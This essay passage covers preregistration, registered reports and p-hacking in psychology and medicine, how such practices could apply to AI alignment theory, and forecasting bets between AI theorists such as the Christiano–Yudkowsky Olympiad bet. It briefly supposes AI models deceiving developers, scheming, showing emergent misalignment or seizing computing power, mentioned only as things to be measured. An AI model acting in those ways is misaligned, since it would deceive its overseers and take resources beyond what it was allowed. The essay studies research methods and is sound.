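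By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That 5% applies to a single test chosen in advance. Someone who runs k independent tests where there is no real effect has a 1 − 0.95^k chance of getting at least one significant result, which is 23% for five tests and 51% for fourteen. Trying different analyses until one gives the desired result is called p-hacking. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a 2011 simulation of five common choices, including which of two outcomes to report, whether to add participants, and whether to drop an experimental condition. Together these choices raised the false positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

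P-hacking can make a significant result weak evidence that an effect is real. Suppose a reader thinks it 20% likely that an effect is real, and a real effect would produce a significant result 80% of the time. With one planned test and a 5% false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so a significant result raises the reader's credence from 20% to 80%. If p-hacking raises the false-positive rate to 60%, the ratio is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, even if a real effect always produces a significant result. The reader's credence should then rise to at most 29%.

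A researcher may also notice a pattern in the data, think of a hypothesis that explains it, and write the paper as if the hypothesis had come first. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". People who said they had always expected emergent misalignment may have done something similar when recalling what they used to think. Neither practice requires dishonesty, because a researcher who has looked at the data can easily come to believe that the analysis that worked was the obvious one.

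### Registries and registered reports

Researchers usually preregister by uploading a plan to a public registry, which timestamps it. In most cases nobody reviews the plan, and the researchers are responsible for following it. They can still leave a result unpublished because it is disappointing, and a journal can still reject it for that reason.

A registered report removes the journal's part of this problem. Researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect data, and reviewers decide whether the study could answer a question worth asking. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can add unplanned analyses if they label them. *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. The *European Journal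 of Parapsychology* ran an early version from 1976 to 1992, after parapsychologists argued about whether journals were hiding failed experiments on psychic powers.

### How often the hypothesis turns out to be right

If researchers had been choosing hypotheses and analyses to fit their data, fewer should report success when they have to commit to both in advance. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, tested this by comparing 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, chosen at random from those described as testing a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

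The 96% is too high to be an honest success rate. If a share t of hypotheses are true, and studies detect a true effect 80% of the time, the share of positive results should be

0.80 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

Studies with 80% statistical power would support only 80% of their hypotheses even if every hypothesis were true. The 44% rate in registered reports would more believably mean that about half are true. The comparison with standard papers somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it counted partial support as success and researchers may choose registered reports for riskier questions. Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias or fewer false positives could plausibly explain much of the gap.

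Several teams have since made similar comparisons. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched each of 193 psychology studies that had won a prize or badge for preregistration with an unregistered study from the same year on a similar topic. It excluded registered reports. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers published in 2024. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied registered reports in sport and exercise science. Wiseman and Watt used a parapsychology registry in Edinburgh whose administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and ask for changes to nearly all of them.

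| Comparison | Kind of commitment | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered report | 44% | 96% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Registered report | 54% | 79% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Plan reviewed by a registry | 16% | 47% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Preregistration | 46% | 57% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration | 69% | 68% |

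(The teams counted success differently. Bennett and colleagues counted papers whose results fully supported their hypotheses, for example, while Tsai and colleagues counted every hypothesis separately. Each row is therefore more informative than a comparison between rows.)

The gaps are largest where somebody examined the plan. Wiseman and Watt likewise suggest that registries reduce questionable practices only when there is real scrutiny and researchers can't hide their plans afterwards. Their study is a useful test because most scientists think psychic powers don't exist. If that's right, and the experiments are otherwise sound, only about 5% of the hypotheses should succeed. In the study, 95 of the 204 unregistered hypotheses succeeded, compared with 16 of the 100 registered ones. The registered rate is much closer to 5% but still about three times too high. Wiseman and Watt mention flaws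 that no analysis plan can fix, such as a participant picking up hints about the right answer. Also, 15 of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry had posted no results.

None of these comparisons can prove that review was the cause, because researchers chose for themselves whether to commit. Careful people may both preregister and run better experiments. This weakness is common. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review, found 105 studies of such reforms, only five of them randomized experiments. But if careful people are the ones who preregister, van den Akker and colleagues' finding of no gap at all is harder to explain. They considered whether larger samples had helped the preregistered studies detect real effects, which would hide a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

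The preregistered studies did show signs of better planning. Their median sample was 216 participants, compared with 116 for the others, and 55% included a sample-size calculation, compared with 23%. Preregistration didn't seem to slow publication. Reviews took an average of 258 days for preregistered papers and 269 for the rest.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers assessed 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour, and no lower for novelty or creativity. Some psychologists had worried that reviewing plans in advance would make research dull.

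### Heart trials before and after 2000

Medical researchers began preregistering studies before psychologists did. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication.

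The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate. Unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the change, because researchers published nearly all trials of this size in both periods.

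But every trial after 2000 was registered and no trial before it was, so anything else that changed around that time could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some candidates. For example, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods. They take improvements in ordinary heart care more seriously, since better care would leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't infer a cause. In addition, their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded in the 1990s. Many of these were probably registered after they had begun, though still before their results were published.

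### Whether researchers follow their plans

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked whether studies that had earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017 followed their plans, as readers tend to assume. They had to exclude 11 of the 38 plans. For four, they couldn't be sure which document was the final plan, and the other seven lacked basic details, such as the statistical analysis or the number of participants.

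Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the paper didn't fully disclose, most often to the statistical analysis (13 studies) or to the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). Some changes were harmless, such as when one team planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and said so. Some researchers told Claesen and colleagues that a journal's reviewers had asked for the changes, and others said they had thought the details too trivial to mention. Claesen and colleagues don't treat the changes as evidence of cheating, but a reader who trusted the badge would have been misinformed about most of these studies.

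They also counted a change only if the paper clearly contradicted the plan, so a researcher could do well on their test by writing a vague plan.

*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found no sign that newer plans were more detailed or that researchers followed them more closely, although Claesen and colleagues had hoped that psychologists would improve with practice. Templates that asked for more information did produce more usable plans. Peter Clayson's study of brain-wave research found that only 15 of 92 published papers fully followed their plans, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. That sample included registered reports, so reviewing a plan in advance doesn't guarantee that the final paper will match it.

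Some of the changes affect the hypotheses themselves. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. About half of the studies left out a hypothesis that was in the plan, more than half added one that wasn't, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. Bennett and colleagues found that 93 of 134 preregistered sports science papers with a hypothesis had registered a different one or none. This may be why preregistration made so little difference to success rates in their study.

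A theorist could likewise register ten forecasts and discuss only the four that came true. Casper avoided this by grading all ten of his.

### A retraction over preregistration

*High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023, looked like excellent news for reformers. It reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's experiments, using large samples, preregistration and open materials. Effects in the repeats were on average 97% as large as in the originals, and 86% of the repeats gave a significant result in the expected direction, according to the student magazine Spiegeloog. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* cited the paper as evidence that low replicability isn't inevitable. The centre promotes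 preregistration, and its director, Brian Nosek, had led one of the four laboratories.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, had prompted an investigation that lasted more than seven months (Jessica Hullman, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, 2024). According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the paper misstated which hypotheses the project was designed to test and reported the data and analyses incompletely. The paper also said that the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title were preregistered, but they weren't, and the authors had chosen some of them after seeing the data.

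The retraction shows that some of the best-known supporters of preregistration could publish a headline claim that no plan covered, and that reviewers could miss this. The critics could challenge the claim because a registered plan is a dated document that anyone can compare with the paper. The retraction doesn't mean that the 16 effects were false or that preregistration is useless. Even without the retraction, the project couldn't have shown how much preregistration helped, because the laboratories had used it together with several other reforms.

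### When the theory is weak

Preregistration can stop a researcher from changing a prediction, but not from deriving it badly. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, argue that what researchers can learn about a theory from a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents that theory. If the model represents it poorly, better statistics won't help much. They also doubt that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

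The psychologist Gregory Francis asked what researchers without a theory would be preregistering other than guesses. "What if the predictions were generated by coin flips?" he wrote, as quoted in *The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020). The post's example is a preregistered study of whether seeing inequality in everyday life affects support for redistributing wealth. The result went in the opposite direction from the prediction, which noise could explain, yet the study was presented as real-world evidence that seeing inequality reduces support. Preregistration exposed the failed prediction, but the theory was too loose for the failure to count against it.

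Some psychologists think this problem is so widespread that their field has a "theory crisis" beneath its replication crisis. *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration*, written for the Psychonomic Society, criticizes experimental psychologists for putting much of their effort into discovering and confirming effects and too little into explaining them. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes the related point that every finding in a literature could replicate and the findings could still be unconnected facts.

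Defenders of preregistration answer that its purpose is more modest. Daniël Lakens, whose view Maziarz summarizes, argues that it lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely a false claim would be to fail it. In the earlier example, a claim about an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of passing one planned test and a 60% chance of passing after p-hacking. The resulting papers may look identical, so a reader needs the preregistered plan to tell them apart.

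Rubin (2025) objects that many arguments for preregistration rely on a distinction between "confirmatory" and "exploratory" research that has no agreed formal definition. He also thinks that preregistration helps readers judge severity only if researchers aren't allowed to deviate from the plan. Lakens considers some deviations beneficial, for instance when the data break an assumption that the planned analysis depends on. The dispute is easier to settle in practice, because researchers can report both the planned and the revised analysis. van den Akker and colleagues did this in their comparison of 193 pairs of studies. They decided after preregistering that they should exclude predictions of no effect, explained why, and reported that the result was nearly the same with and without the exclusion.

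Lakens is mostly concerned with the step from the data to a specific hypothesis, such as "this group will score higher", while Szollosi and colleagues are mostly concerned with the step from that hypothesis to the theory. Preregistration can restore the likelihood ratio of 16 between an effect and no effect. But if two rival theories both predict the effect, preregistration leaves the ratio between them at 1.

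Maziarz raises a different problem, which he calls "pre-hacking". Journals favor surprising results, and small design choices can change an experiment's result. A team that wants to contradict the existing literature can therefore look for a design likely to do so, preregister it, and follow the plan exactly. If many teams do this, they will produce honest, well-documented studies that disagree with one another. His argument is strongest where results are this sensitive to design, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a team chose its design to get a contrary result.

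### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning has a similar problem. Researchers often judge a paper by whether its method beats the previous best score on a standard test. According to *The pre-registration experiment*, a proposal for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, this encourages researchers to leave out failed experiments, which other groups then unknowingly repeat.

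The organizers had already tried preregistration on a small scale in computer vision in 2019. At the 2020 workshop, authors submitted papers that described a planned experiment but contained no results. Reviewers had no scores to compare, so they judged the argument for the idea and the quality of the design. Authors ran the experiments after acceptance. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* describes the 2020 event as a successful pilot and proposes a full cycle of review for 2021. Both workshops published proceedings. In Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues' *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, one paper is about how much it matters which examples people label first when a model will later help choose the rest.

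These trials show that machine learning researchers can write and review papers without results. The proceedings alone cannot show whether the format made the findings more reliable, because the authors volunteered for it and there was no matched group of ordinary papers.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose adapting preregistration to research that aims to predict outcomes accurately and doesn't usually start with a hypothesis about a cause. They worry that researchers may make decisions after looking at the data or accidentally reuse test data, the examples set aside for measuring a finished model. A model can look good on examples that influenced its design and then do worse on new ones.

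In research on language models, a plan's registration date is weaker evidence than in psychology that the prediction came before the results. A psychologist who wants to see the results first has to recruit and test people, which takes time and leaves records. Someone studying an existing language model can often run the experiment in an afternoon and then register the result as a prediction. To rule this out, researchers could register predictions about a model that its developer hasn't yet trained, or have another team choose the test questions and keep them secret until the plan is public.

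### What conceptual AI research can borrow

A theorist can preregister a prediction about how a particular model will behave, much as a psychologist preregisters one about people. The theorist should put every prediction in one dated document, because Claesen and colleagues sometimes couldn't tell which of several files was the preregistered plan. A forecast scattered across a blog post, its later edits and a comment thread will cause the same confusion.

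The document should also list the auxiliary assumptions needed to derive the prediction from the theory. In psychology, a plan that includes only the hypothesis and the statistical test doesn't address Szollosi's objection.

Theorists can disclose their deviations too, and will probably have more than psychologists. A theorist who redefines "goal" partway through should report both definitions in the final write-up, and whether the prediction would have succeeded under each. If it succeeds only under the new definition, the result is weak evidence for the original theory and a reason to try the new definition on another model.

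Reviewing plans before the results are known looks like the most valuable practice to copy, since it did better than unreviewed plans in comparisons from psychology and parapsychology. For conceptual work, the reviewers' main job would be to examine the step from theory to prediction. A reviewer who holds the rival view could say how likely the same result is on that view, so that the theorist can redesign an uninformative experiment before spending money on it. A reviewer might also have noticed the muddled wording of Roger's fourth prediction about scheming.

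Like the journal, a forum, workshop or funder could accept the theoretical argument and the planned test together and commit to publishing the outcome either way. A theorist whose prediction failed would then have less reason to withhold the result. Given Maziarz's worry about pre-hacking, reviewers should ask why the theorist chose this model and these prompts. For example, emergent misalignment appears consistently in only some models, so someone who already knew which ones could register a prediction about them that looked impressive.

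The argument for the theory itself is harder to preregister, because the theorist can reach a conclusion without analyzing a dataset. Psychologists can write their plan before they collect or look at their data. A theorist has usually known the relevant examples for years and can't set that knowledge aside while working out the theory. After seeing the examples, the theorist mostly chooses premises and definitions. A date on the finished argument doesn't show how many other versions the theorist tried and dropped.

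Conceptual arguments also have no fixed analysis. Statisticians can set a 5% false positive rate because they can calculate how often chance would produce a given result under a given test. Nobody can calculate how often a persuasive argument about advanced AI would turn up if its conclusion were false. Reviewers can find a bad inference or an unstated premise, but they can't assign the argument an error rate, so preregistering an essay wouldn't produce anything like the jump from 1.7 to 16 in the likelihood ratio. Theorists could still publish the arguments they abandoned and explain why, which would at least show readers how hard they had searched.

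Psychologists also have fairly settled ways of measuring many of the things they study. In the 300 studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined in 2024, researchers described their measures better than the other parts of their plans, and kept to them more closely. Alignment theorists often disagree about what counts as a goal or as deception, and because much of their work is settling such questions, they may lose something by fixing a definition too early. A plan for a single experiment can avoid this by using a definition for that experiment only, such as "the model takes the computing power in at least 5 of 100 runs", while the theorist keeps revising the broader concept.

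## Writing a bet between people who disagree

Someone who bets money against a prediction has more reason to read its wording closely and work out what they expect than a reviewer, who loses nothing by approving an uninformative test. Economists have long urged scientists to bet on their disagreements, and several people who disagree about advanced AI have tried it.

### The case for betting

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that academic life rewards people for being popular and telling a good story, whether or not they turn out to be right. He cited a challenge from about 1651 as an early alternative. Chemical physicians, whom the established physicians had shut out of teaching, proposed a bet with a stake of 300 florins. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat half each, and compare the number of funerals.

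Hanson wanted a market in such bets. A bank would take $10 and issue two coupons, one worth $10 if a claim proves true and one worth $10 if it proves false. The bank risks nothing, because exactly one coupon will pay. If people trade the first coupon at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true. Hanson imagined Alfred Wegener using such a market in 1915, when he proposed that continents drift and other scientists called it impossible. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, thereby claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents would have had to leave that figure unchallenged or risk money to lower it.

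During the 2012 American election, Nate Silver, who forecast elections for the *New York Times*, offered to bet on his forecast, and the paper's public editor objected. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2012) replied in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* that the paper should require its pundits to bet. Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes Tabarrok's scheme, in which the paper would stake part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choose his side at random, and tell him which side only after the election.

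This works in a slightly surprising way. Because the side is random, Silver's average winnings are zero whatever odds he names. But if he says p and the true chance is q, the variance of his winnings on a $1 contract (the average of the squared gain or loss) is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is also his expected Brier score. It is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster who dislikes risk does best by getting the odds right.

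Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics set up a market on which psychology papers would fail to replicate after discussing Hanson's idea, according to *Gambling Can Save Science* (Marginal Revolution, 2015). *Prediction Markets for Science* (Simply Statistics, 2015) objected that few traders will have run an experiment, so most contribute only opinions. One of Hanson's scenarios answers this objection for ordinary science. A laboratory spends $300,000 measuring the mass of a particle, quietly buys bets before publishing, and makes $400,000 when the market accepts its result. No laboratory can do this for a claim about superintelligence, so a market in such claims would mostly collect opinions.

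### What a refusal to bet tells you

People have good reasons to turn down some bets they expect to win. The economist Noah Smith pointed out in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that the risk of a bet depends on everything else a person owns. An engineer whose job depends on the AI boom might bet against AI progress as insurance, while expecting to lose the bet. The same engineer might believe in rapid progress but refuse to bet on it, because in a slump they could lose the stake as well as their job. Hanson accepted that bets reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, but he found it hard to imagine anyone with strong opinions who couldn't afford to risk $10 a year on them.

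Tyler Cowen, another economist, feared that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas, and suggested that scholars reveal their investments instead, since these are their real bets. Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Hanson would also let people float wild ideas without betting on them. Caplan also thought investments reveal too little. In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*, he argues that someone who predicts unemployment will fall to 4% may have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect such a fall. Investments reveal even less about people's views on alignment, since no company's shares pay out when an AI system turns out to have been deceiving its developers.

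Well-known people also receive more challenges than they can consider. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado favours betting but sympathizes with Cowen, who had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as Dourado and presumably that many more strangers picking fights with him. A stranger's offer is also a reason for caution. Hanson advises people to decline odd bets even when they can't see how they would lose, because the person offering may have found a trick in the wording.

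Wealth also affects how much confidence a bet shows. A $1,000 bet may be trivial to one theorist and a month's rent to the other, so accepting it doesn't show that they are equally confident. Hanson replied to this objection that rich people who bet carelessly will lose their money. That is fair for a market with thousands of bets, but it doesn't help with a single bet between two people, who may do better to stake their reputations.

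Long bets also tie up money. Hanson suggested keeping the stakes in shares so that they earn a return. He expected traders to sell their positions long before the outcome, as 50-year-olds do with 40-year bonds, but two friends with a handshake agreement usually have nobody to sell to.

### Choosing odds between two credences

Suppose a doubter thinks an event is 8% likely and a believer thinks it is 16% likely. They put $100 in a pot, and the winner takes it all. The believer supplies a share p of the pot and the doubter supplies the rest. The believer expects to gain 100 × (0.16 − p) dollars and the doubter expects to gain 100 × (p − 0.08), so both should accept any p between 8% and 16%.

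Betting at the midpoint, 12%, splits the expected gain equally. The believer puts in $12, the doubter puts in $88, and each expects to gain $4. At 10% (odds of 9 to 1), the believer expects to gain $6 and the doubter $2.

If they agree in advance to use the midpoint, each has a reason to shade the truth. The believer could claim to be at 12%, which would lower the price to 10%. They can remove this temptation by paying each other the difference between their Brier scores, multiplied by some sum such as $100:

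- If the event happens, the doubter pays 100 × (0.92² − 0.84²) = $14.08.
- If it doesn't, the believer pays 100 × (0.16² − 0.08²) = $1.92.

The ratio of these payments gives the same 12% price, but each person now does best on average by stating their real credence. Each expects to gain 100 × (0.16 − 0.08)² = 64 cents. The stakes grow with the disagreement, so two people who nearly agree will bet very little.

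### The search for a disagreement

The most closely watched bet between AI theorists used these two credences. It grew out of a dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being useful to being far more powerful than humanity. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he defined as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expected something much more sudden. He told Christiano in 2021 that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year and then "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

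The speed of takeoff matters a lot in practice, because alignment methods have to work almost the first time if takeoff is sudden. A gradual takeoff lets researchers practise on dangerous but manageable systems and gives governments time to react.

Later that year Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, looked for something to bet on. In their published transcript, Cotra reminds Yudkowsky that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky liked. She proposed betting on how many of a set of performance measures would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky was pessimistic because he and Christiano each thought their own view fitted the present world, so each would look up the existing trend and predict that it would continue. He imagined that if he objected that a trend supported *his* theory, Christiano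 would laugh and use it anyway. He was more interested in cases where Christiano would bet against the best professional forecasters.

If both sides derive their forecasts from the same graph, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody learns anything about takeoff. Astral Codex Ten says the two worlds "look the same until you are dead", because everything grows steadily on both theories.

### The Olympiad bet

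Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve six problems, worth seven points each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms in February 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would reach the gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

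Christiano gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 unless that was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Readers with competition experience objected that some problems that are very hard for teenagers can be solved by a long mechanical calculation, which a computer can do easily. A member of another contest's jury thought existing methods could probably solve most of the geometry, and noted that the 2015 contest had five problems of kinds that suit machines. Christiano largely agreed. He said the chance of gold came mostly from the possibility of a lucky year, and that the "hardest problem" criterion was noisy in a different way.

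They staked no money. Christiano proposed that the winner receive "epistemic credit", measured in bits, by comparing the probabilities each man had given to what happened:

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky if an AI won gold

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano if none did

This is the difference between their base-2 log scores, so one bit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. Readers who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano would have to win nearly eight such bets to make up for losing one, which is fair, since he thought he was more than eleven times as likely to win as to lose. He invited Yudkowsky to name a probability above 16%, which would have gained Yudkowsky more credit after a gold and lost him more without one. Yudkowsky didn't name one, so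 Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16%.

One reader thought doubling was far too much and would have used a factor of 1.05. Christiano accepted that this was reasonable and moved the advice into a footnote. He explained that the bits compare two forecasts, each based on a few hours' thought, and that a person's forecast is an imperfect guide to their model of AI.

### What Christiano said he would conclude

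Christiano also said how a gold would change his views, which makes the bet much more useful to readers. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

As with any crux, these numbers have to satisfy the coherence condition. If Christiano started at 30%, gave a gold an 8% chance and would have moved to 50% after one, then without one he should have ended at (30 − 0.08 × 50)/0.92, or about 28.3%. His figures also show how strongly he connected the contest to takeoff. A move from odds of 3:7 to 1:1 is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Given the 8% overall chance, he must have thought a gold about 13% likely if takeoff will be hard and about 6% likely if it won't.

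That connection seems too strong given the rest of his post. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, or on whether progress is smooth in areas where many people are working, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. The two men couldn't find a disagreement about any of the questions that did bear on these things. A reader could reasonably accept the one bit and ignore the 20 points.

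### Settling it

Yudkowsky spoke of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano required an AI built before the contest. By Christiano's reading, a system that solved the 2025 problems in December 2025 wouldn't count unless it had existed in July. Traders argued for months about the difference between the two wordings on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged success. Some wanted to count a new model's score on the 2024 problems, but Christiano ruled on Manifold that only the 2025 contest still mattered.

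Before that contest he published much more detailed rules. The system could write ordinary or computer-checked proofs, but it had to choose a single answer to each problem and finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. He would give no partial credit. A company could divide its computers among a hundred approaches, but couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He said he would have given 10% to a version of the bet that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and a much higher probability to one that allowed any old contest at any time.

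OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result two days later. Each system solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Forecasters in an earlier tournament had also given this result low odds.

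The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results depend heavily on the conditions, because students would also do much better if a team leader could give them extra days, let them work together and submit only the best answer. Christiano's rules had already covered several of these possibilities, so he had little to dispute.

The result was a less clear test of Christiano's expectations. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem, which neither system solved. That was Problem 6, a combinatorics problem of the kind Christiano had thought language models were very unlikely to manage. He gets no credit for this, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the year's problems happened to be a poor test, because the five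 that the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had worried about a lucky year much like this.

The market resolved "yes" on 9 December 2025, and a reader of the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had written on Manifold beforehand that the two would work out how the bet settled and, he hoped, explain it in some detail. He doesn't seem to have published an explanation, so only Christiano, who lost, has clearly acknowledged the outcome.

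### What the bet revealed

Yudkowsky won his bit fairly, but the bet is only weak evidence about takeoff, because Christiano explained his low odds mostly in terms of mathematics. In 2021 he first thought that gold was far more than five years away. Within a week he had revised this sharply after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without any new evidence about AI. He later thought that wanting to be consistent had kept his final number too low. He said that people often overestimate how hard their own speciality is for others, and that progress had also been fast, near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

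He also blamed adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he most disagreed with. This can happen whenever people search for something to bet on. If two people go through dozens of questions and agree on nearly all of them, the exception may come from a hasty guess by one of them rather than from a difference between their theories of AI.

Christiano was also uneasy that he had ended up with the more extreme position. The two had looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make a surprising prediction too, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky objected that he had named several events that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and the world economy doubling over some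 four-year period before the world ends.

Christiano didn't expect the first two either, but he offered to bet on growth. He gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, because of automation rather than, say, recovery from a pandemic. (Four years at 10% would increase output by 46%, so this is an easier target than a doubling.) Yudkowsky would struggle to collect on this bet, because he would have to wait until 2045 to win, and his theory predicts that growth stays normal until everyone dies. Christiano suggested paying him once the end looked near enough to rule out four years of fast growth, for instance after a year of 50% growth that followed a year of less than 10%. He admitted that this was unsatisfying, and in the scenario Yudkowsky thought most likely, there wouldn't be even that brief warning.

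### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who predicts human extinction can't collect after being proved right, so the other person has to pay first. In a 2017 bet, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

If we ignore the 13-year wait, Yudkowsky breaks even when 200 × (1 − p) = 100, where p is his probability that the world will end. That gives p = 50%. But most people prefer money now to money later. If that preference is worth 3% a year to Yudkowsky, $100 in 2017 is worth about $147 to him in 2030, and his break-even probability falls to about 27%. At 5.5% a year, it falls to zero. The bet is then a high-interest loan, and anyone happy to borrow on those terms could accept it without believing in doom at all.

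Readers made the same point when discussing *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a later offer by Barnett and Besiroglu. One suggested that people who expect an apocalypse take high-interest loans from people who don't. Another asked why they wouldn't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. A person who can get a bank loan at 3% shouldn't borrow from Caplan at 5.5%, however frightened they are. So readers can't infer much about how likely someone thinks an apocalypse is from whether they accept such a bet, unless they also know how easily that person can borrow. Caplan also has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay him.

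Similar problems affect bets on when powerful AI will arrive, because people who expect it soon also expect money to matter less afterwards. In the discussion *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, someone asked the proposer how much later a partner would have to expect powerful AI to be indifferent to the bet. The proposer hoped to find terms that appealed to both sides, even if they had to judge those terms by intuition.

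### Barnett's offer

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to avoid the problem by betting on milestones well short of catastrophe. They were answering a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven achievements:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
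- more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS
- a gold medal at the Olympiad, on Christiano's criteria
- a training run that used over 10³⁰ operations or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
- a robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at about human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026, or at 3 to 1 in their favour that no more than one would happen by the start of 2030. Tomás B. accepted the first bet at $500 each. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the second, risking $1,500 against their $500.

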